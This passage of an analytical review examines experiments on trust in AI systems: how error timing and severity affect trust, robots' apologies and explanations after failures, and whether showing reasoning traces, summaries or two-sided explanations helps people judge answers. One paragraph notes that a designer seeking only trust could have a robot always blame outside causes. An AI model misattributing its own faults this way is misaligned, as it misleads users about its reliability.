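The order of events has no lasting effect on trust in Guo and Yang's model. If the wrong total in the table had come first, trust would have fallen further, from 0.70 to 0.47, but it would still have reached 0.68 after five right totals. If people's final trust depends on when an error occurred, something other than the number of right and wrong results must matter, such as a tendency to give recent events more weight.

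*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 364 people. Each played a military operator looking for threats or a social media moderator protecting children, and reviewed 14 images that an AI system had labelled. After each image they learned whether the label was right. The system made either no errors or one false alarm, which came on the first image, the last image or a random one in between. Another group had judged beforehand which false alarms were severe. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, from 1 to 5.

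| | Error on the first image | Error at a random point | Error on the last image | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe error | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor error | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Minor errors made no visible difference to trust, wherever they came, so seeing an algorithm err doesn't always turn people against it. Severe errors lowered trust, most of all on the last image. The two groups that saw no error differed by 0.14 points, which roughly indicates how much the averages vary for reasons unrelated to errors.

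Freel and colleagues conclude that late severe errors damage trust the most, but the evidence that they do more damage than early ones is weak. The difference in trust between a severe error on the last image and one on the first is 0.26 points, and the paper does not list it among the significant comparisons. If the groups were of equal size, a simple test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.06. When the researchers left out the groups without errors, the overall effect of timing was barely significant (p = 0.047).

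They also conclude that people forgave late severe errors in the social media role but not in the military one. Compared with no error, a late severe error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military role and 0.55 in the social media role. The smaller drop was not significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, but it is too large to call forgiveness. A direct test found no sign that the effects of severity and timing differed between the two roles (p = 0.58).

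The late error was also a recent one. People who saw the error on the last image gave their rating before seeing any more correct labels, while those who saw it on the first image had since seen 13. One participant described such a recovery as going from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". The result is compatible with that of Martell and colleagues, who found that trust was lowest straight after an early error. To find out whether late errors do more lasting harm, researchers would have to show both groups the same number of correct labels after the error before asking for a rating. Earlier studies of robots had mixed results. Freel and colleagues cite one in which errors at the end did the most damage and another in which severe errors at the start did.

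### Apologies, explanations and promises

Most research on repairing trust in machines concerns short messages given after a failure. *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) covers 22 studies of human–robot interaction and sorts the messages into apologies, denials, explanations and promises. An explanation in this research is typically one sentence about the cause, for example that the robot missed an object because its sensors needed calibrating.

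Apologies repaired trust in three studies, failed to in two and damaged it in one. Promises on their own worked in one study and failed in another. Explanations did worst, repairing trust in one study and failing in five. In another study, explanations were less effective the more serious the failure was. Esterwood and Robert point out that the failures differed in severity across studies, which may explain some of the apparent differences between messages.

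The content of an explanation also affects how well trust recovers. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot strayed from a person's directions. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed outside circumstances and worst when it blamed its own lack of integrity. People are right to forgive the robot when the outside cause is real. But a designer who wanted only to restore trust would have reason to blame outside causes every time, and users would then learn nothing about the robot's own faults.

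Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, compared the four kinds of message over repeated failures. According to a University of Michigan School of Information news release about the study, *Robot* (2023), 240 people did a task with a robot that made three mistakes and followed them with repair messages. By the third mistake, none of the messages fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness.

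Messages could be useful without meeting the demanding standard of fully restoring trust. Three failures in a row would lower the hypothetical customer's trust from 0.85 to 0.49. If a message halved the weight of each failure, trust would fall only to 0.62, though that is still a large loss. Full restoration may not be desirable after three failures with no sign of improvement.

Promising to do better after an error is particularly risky, because repeating the error also breaks the promise. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust dropped more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler attempts to repair trust.

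These messages give no evidence that the system has changed. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of apologies by AI systems, argues that an apology that leads people to expect improvement is empty unless the system demonstrates that improvement. The review found no study with human participants that directly tested such demonstrations. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which a system performed well after a single failure, as in the study by Martell and colleagues, where 17 trivia answers followed the error. Those answers did not demonstrate improvement, because the model had not changed. A proper test would have a system fail repeatedly, then either give participants a message (an apology, explanation or promise), stop making the mistake, or do both.

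### Repeated use with the reasoning on display

None of these experiments let users follow a system's reasoning through a series of answers. The drones gave alerts, the image classifier gave labels, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants judged forecasts by their results. The trivia players had confidence scores, a general account of the system's abilities or a means of control. The robots, the LEGO assistant and the chatbot that corrected its own health claim each gave a message about a particular failure, during or after it. Webb and colleagues mention a somewhat closer study by Kox and colleagues, in which more transparent explanations of a robot's mistake led to higher and more stable trust. But those explanations accounted for a failure and did not help people judge an answer before they used it.

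This leaves out what may be the main long-term advantage of displayed reasoning. A customer who sees only that £513 was wrong has to trust the assistant less for every kind of order. A customer who has seen the working knows that the assistant misread the discount, and can still trust it for orders without one. In the model, this customer would keep a separate tally for each kind of order. After the error, trust would fall to 0.68 for discounted orders and stay at 0.85 for the rest, provided that the assistant's mistakes occur mainly with discounts and the displayed working reflects how it makes them.

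To test this, researchers could give people a long series of answers with errors concentrated in one type of task, and show the reasoning to half the participants. Average trust might recover equally fast in both groups while only the group shown the reasoning learned which answers to reject. The researchers would also need to record whether people kept reading the reasoning. After 30 correct totals, a customer may have stopped looking at the working and would then miss a visible mistake in the thirty-first.

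## Full traces, summaries and two-sided explanations

How much of the working a customer keeps reading depends partly on its length and on what the designer has left in. Suppose the assistant's full trace for the 12 chairs runs to two pages. Somewhere in the middle, the assistant considers whether the discount covers delivery, finds the terms unclear, assumes that it does and arrives at a total of £513. A customer who skims will probably miss that doubt. A summary might read "Added delivery to the price of the chairs and took off 10%." The customer will read all of that, but it leaves out the doubt. A two-sided explanation gives reasons why the answer may be right and reasons why it may be wrong. It could include the total if the discount covers only the chairs, £516, so that the customer sees the one thing to check, which is whether the discount covers delivery.

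Before users can notice a doubt or mistake, it has to survive into the display. If *k* is the chance that it does, *r* the chance that they read that part and *n* the chance that they see why it matters, then

$$\text{chance of noticing} = k \times r \times n$$

Suppose a user reads 30% of a full trace, which contains all of the AI's important doubts, or 90% of a summary that keeps a quarter of them. If the user recognises half of the important doubts they read, they will notice 15% of all the important doubts from the trace and about 11% from the summary. If the summary kept half of the doubts, they would notice about 23%. Which form works better therefore depends on how much the summary keeps and how much of each form people read. None of the experiments below measured how much the summaries kept or how much of the traces people read.

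### What each display keeps

Palod and colleagues show several ways of displaying the correct answer that DeepSeek's R1 model gave to a calculus problem. In the trace, R1 applies a rule about symmetry, writes "But wait: Is that property always valid?" and derives the rule again before continuing. After reaching the answer, it writes "But wait" again, this time about how to format the letter A in its reply rather than about the mathematics.

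The summary contains neither. It states the rule as a fact and reports the result "after performing the necessary calculations". A smaller OpenAI model wrote it and was told to be concise and to highlight "key events and outcomes" in less than 250 words. It was not told to include doubts or abandoned steps. In this case, leaving out R1's check of the rule also removed a reason for readers to trust the answer.

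A third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations that came after the answer. For a one-sided explanation, it received the question and R1's answer and had to explain why the answer was correct, even if it was wrong. For a two-sided explanation, it had to argue both for and against the answer. Its case against the calculus answer lists possible errors, such as forgetting a factor of a half. R1 had made none of them, and V3's instructions did not include R1's trace.

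The two-sided format presents a case against every answer, so the presence of objections is no more informative than a hedge on every answer. The format can help only if the objections are more convincing when the answer is wrong. Unlike a hedge, however, a specific objection gives the user something to check.

### Displays in commercial products

DeepSeek's R1 shows its full trace, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) add that ChatGPT typically puts the reasoning in a drop-down panel that users can open. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) describe the displays in ChatGPT and Gemini as abbreviated paragraphs of the reasoning process.

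Accounts conflict on what OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models show. Fernandes and colleagues write that these models expose complete traces. Palod and colleagues write that they show a commentary that differs from the actual intermediate text and that the models may produce after the answer. These descriptions all concern models from 2025, and companies can change what they display at any time, so users may now see something else.

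Putting the reasoning in a drop-down panel lowers *r* in the formula above, because some users won't open it. If one user in ten does, even a summary that kept every doubt would warn at most one in ten. The null result for on-demand reasoning in Sun and colleagues' small experiment offers little reassurance, because people in an experiment have more reason than most users to open the reasoning.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

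To compare the displays, Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates and gave them problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They wanted participants who could follow the reasoning but not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged whether R1's answers to eight problems were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of about 25 people.

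| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

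In the paper's table, participants shown the reasoning trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers than with the answer alone, and the same share of the wrong ones. These results don't support the abstract, which describes traces as "persuasive but not informative" and says that they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. That description fits the one-sided explanation better, since acceptance rose by 14 points for right answers and by 4 for wrong ones.

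Two other claims in the paper conflict with its figures. According to the introduction, traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was lower with every explanation than without one. According to the abstract, only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but they did this just as well with the trace.

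The significance tests compare each display only with the two-sided explanation, so they can't show whether the other displays differ from one another. Two results were significant. Participants judged answers more accurately with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one (p = 0.017). The trace did not differ significantly from the two-sided explanation in overall accuracy (p = 0.93), acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.14) or acceptance of right ones (p = 0.07).

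Even the two significant results need confirmation. They come from a regression that accounts for differences between people and between problems, but simpler comparisons in the same appendix give confidence intervals that include zero for both. The regression's intervals are also narrower than they would be if every judgement had come from a different person, although accounting for repeated judgements normally widens them.

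No published test compares the trace with the answer alone. A simple test on the published rates gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the rise in acceptance of right answers, and about 0.13 for the rise in people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence is probably weaker than these values suggest, because the test treats each judgement as independent. The experiment gives no sign that people accepted more wrong answers with traces than with the answer alone, but it doesn't establish that traces made them better at judging answers.

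### Readers who could follow the trace

After each judgement, participants said whether the display had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 57% of traces, 64% of summaries, 72% of two-sided explanations and 83% of one-sided ones. The traces, the only text R1 produced while reaching its answer, thus came last, and the one-sided explanations, which a different model wrote afterwards, came first. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati in which users found reasoning traces the hardest to interpret. The diagrams in *ReTrace* were meant to make traces easier to follow, but the study's questions were too easy to show whether such diagrams help people catch errors.

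Easier reading may not help people judge answers. The published percentages contain enough information to work out acceptance rates separately for displays that participants did and didn't find helpful:

| Display | Helpful: right answers accepted | Helpful: wrong answers accepted | Unhelpful: right answers accepted | Unhelpful: wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 89% | 84% | 53% | 22% |
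| Summary | 83% | 71% | 32% | 18% |
| One-sided explanation | 79% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 45% | 52% | 50% |

When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 84% of the wrong answers and only slightly more of the right ones. In these cases, the paper's claim that traces persuade people regardless of correctness seems to hold. Participants told right answers from wrong ones almost only when they found the trace unhelpful. With two-sided explanations, by contrast, the people who could tell the difference were those who found the explanations helpful.

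One possible reason is that reasoning models tend to write longer traces when they are wrong. Readers who rejected an answer because its trace confused them would then often be right. But Palod and colleagues did not relate participants' judgements to the length of the traces or the amount of backtracking. Participants also answered the question about helpfulness after judging the answer, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer. They rejected only 15 of the answers whose traces they found helpful, so the contrast between helpful and unhelpful traces could be partly due to chance.

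### More trust without better answers

Participants in that experiment also rated their trust in the system, but the paper doesn't report the ratings. Fernandes and colleagues did report trust, in a much larger experiment with 559 people in the United States. Participants solved ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test, with help from an AI assistant. One group saw only the assistant's answers. Another saw a summary of its reasoning together with each answer. The last group saw a full trace first and had to press a button to see the answer.

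The researchers chose problems on which the assistants were right five times out of ten, so anyone who copied every answer would have scored 5.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of that score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the assistant (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

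Full traces and summaries both raised trust by about 0.2 points and made the assistant more enjoyable to use. Neither made it more accurate, so its performance did not justify the extra trust. Summaries did not change people's scores, and people shown full traces solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups.

All three groups greatly overestimated their scores, although the researchers had promised a bonus to anyone who guessed their score exactly. The overestimate was largest with full traces, at 2.4 problems, compared with 2.0 with summaries and 1.7 with answers alone. Participants in all three groups gave almost the same estimate, so the error was largest with full traces because people did worse without noticing, not because the traces raised their opinion of their own work. In every group, estimates were almost unrelated to actual scores, with correlations of 0.10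 or less.

Participants who enjoyed the interaction more also tended to overestimate their scores more. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that people took a smooth, pleasant exchange as a sign that they were doing well. That is plausible, but people who believe they are doing well may also enjoy a task more.

The groups differed in more than the display, so it is hard to say why scores fell with the full traces. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the answers and summaries, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b wrote the full traces. The two models were right equally often on the chosen problems, but one may have argued for its wrong answers more persuasively. The button was another difference. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge both differences and consider the comparison between summaries and answers alone the cleanest, since GPT-5 produced both. But the summary group also answered three extra questions about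 the assistant's reasoning or answer after each problem, which may have affected their ratings at the end.

Participants' accounts suggest that more copying could be part of the reason, since copying moves scores towards 5. About 35% of the full-trace group described using the assistant mainly as a source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. About one in ten found the full traces a burden. One called them "so incredibly long", and another asked the assistant for a shorter version.

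People judged at least as well with full traces as with the answer alone in the first experiment, but worse in the second. The difference may be due to what participants could do by themselves. The engineering problems in the first experiment were too hard for most people, who did little better than guessing when they saw only R1's answer. The logic problems in the second were not too hard, since people who saw only the assistant's answers solved more of them than the assistant did. A trace may help people who can't work out the answer themselves and hinder those who could have.

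Some results from the engineering problems fit this idea. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each answer whether they could solve the problem:

| Correct judgements when the participant said... | Answer alone | Full trace | Two-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
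| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best when they saw no reasoning. This is only weak evidence, because the first row is based on few judgements and people in different groups may have claimed to know different problems. In the last row, accuracy was slightly higher with the trace than with the two-sided explanation, although the paper recommends the two-sided explanation for these users.

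### When the user knows more than the system

A customer may have information the assistant lacks. For example, if the shop has emailed to say delivery is free this week, the customer should reject any total that includes a delivery charge, even if the arithmetic looks right. Chen and colleagues tested whether displayed reasoning makes people less willing to use such information.

Their 752 participants played hiring managers. Each of 40 applicants had ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula based on all three determined who should be hired. For the first 20 applicants, participants and the AI system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had only the ratings for education and experience. For the last 20, participants also had the rating for personality fit, which counted most, and the researchers told them that the AI system still lacked it. Participants always made their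 own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned money for correct decisions at both stages.

One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. Another saw a short passage of reasoning, and the third saw a long one.

| Reasoning on display | Agreed with the AI, first 20 applicants | Agreed with the AI, last 20 applicants | Gain in accuracy from the first 20 to the last 20 |
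|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Once participants had the extra rating, those who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about four points more often than those who didn't. They knew the AI was missing the most important fact, and they had already committed to their own decision. Chen and colleagues call this a rise in trust, but they measured agreement, which is closer to reliance.

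They also conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge, because accuracy rose less in the groups that saw it. These smaller gains probably overstate the harm. The researchers report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy for the first 20 applicants, when following the AI was a good idea. Those groups therefore started from a higher level, which explains part of the difference in gains. Even with extensive reasoning, accuracy rose by 15 points once people had the extra rating, so they were still using most of what they knew.

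The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference. However, the extensive version gave three arguments for the same recommendation, and the brief version gave only the first of them. Nobody saw an argument for the opposite recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a long trace in which the model switches from one recommendation to another.

### Finding planted errors in six formats

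A designer can also rearrange the reasoning without changing its length much. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, and recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes to check the traces. Each trace contained one planted error or none, and participants had to identify the faulty step or say that there was no error.

| Format | Reported an error in a correct trace | Found the planted error | Preferred it overall |
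|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain steps | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Plain steps, chosen by a vote among several attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

People found the planted error in nearly every trace with plain steps, but in little more than half of those with a plan or a template. That difference is large enough to take seriously even with 50 participants. Errors may be harder to find with a plan or template because it describes the method before applying it, so readers have to compare two accounts of the same reasoning. People did almost as well with a series of smaller problems as with plain steps, so structure does not always get in the way.

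The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. Lim and colleagues found that people reported errors in correct traces 2.7 times as often with smaller problems as with plain steps. Their reported percentages correspond to about 5 false alarms in 24 correct traces with smaller problems and 2 in 26 with plain steps, a difference of three responses.

These traces were also very short, averaging about four steps. Someone who can find a wrong step among four may never reach one in a trace of several pages. The participants knew they were looking for errors, and each faulty trace contained exactly one. The planted errors were not fully matched across formats, because only two formats included them in the factual questions.

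Readers also disagreed about which step mattered most. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), depending on the format. So even after finding an error, a reader will have a harder time judging how serious it is.

### Advice to designers

Users' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a display, and this is the best-supported advice from these experiments. A company that tested displays by asking users about trust, enjoyment or helpfulness could easily pick a one-sided explanation or a plan shown with its execution, and its users would then miss more errors.

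The case for summaries over full traces is less clear. Fernandes and colleagues favour summaries, but their comparison involved two different models. Among the people who judged R1's answers, 60.5% of judgements were correct with the trace and 57.5% with the summary, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Summaries also haven't been shown to save time. In the logic experiment, the summary group took 59 minutes on average and the full-trace group took 51, although the models may have taken different amounts of time to respond.

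Two-sided explanations look promising, mainly in comparison with the answer alone. Whether they are better than a trace depends on how often the system is right. In the experiment with R1, people accepted wrong answers about 7 percentage points less often with the two-sided explanation than with the trace, but they also accepted right answers about 7 points less often. If half of the answers are wrong, these differences cancel out. If people behaved the same way with a system that is right 80% of the time, they would reject about six more right answers and between one and two more wrong ones per 100 answers. The two-sided explanation would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This calculation assumes that the measured differences are real, although neither was statistically significant.

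Fernandes and colleagues also propose that an assistant should ask users for their own view before it shows its reasoning. This is still conjecture, and some evidence suggests it wouldn't be enough. The hiring managers made their own decision every time and still agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning. In the logic experiment, the button was meant to give people time to form a tentative answer, but the group that had it scored lowest. Neither experiment compared people who answered first with people who didn't, so asking first may still help somewhat.

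They also suggest removing human-sounding phrases so that traces read less smoothly. That could remove much of the visible hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm". Users might lose little, since such words are often a weak guide to errors, but no experiment here compared traces with and without them.

Changes of answer are more informative than hesitant wording, and a summary could keep them. In the chairs example, the summary might show that the assistant considered both £516 and £513 and chose £513 because it assumed that the discount covers delivery. This would be nearly as short as an ordinary summary and would show the customer what to check. It would work only if the trace contained both totals, and nobody seems to have tested such summaries with users.
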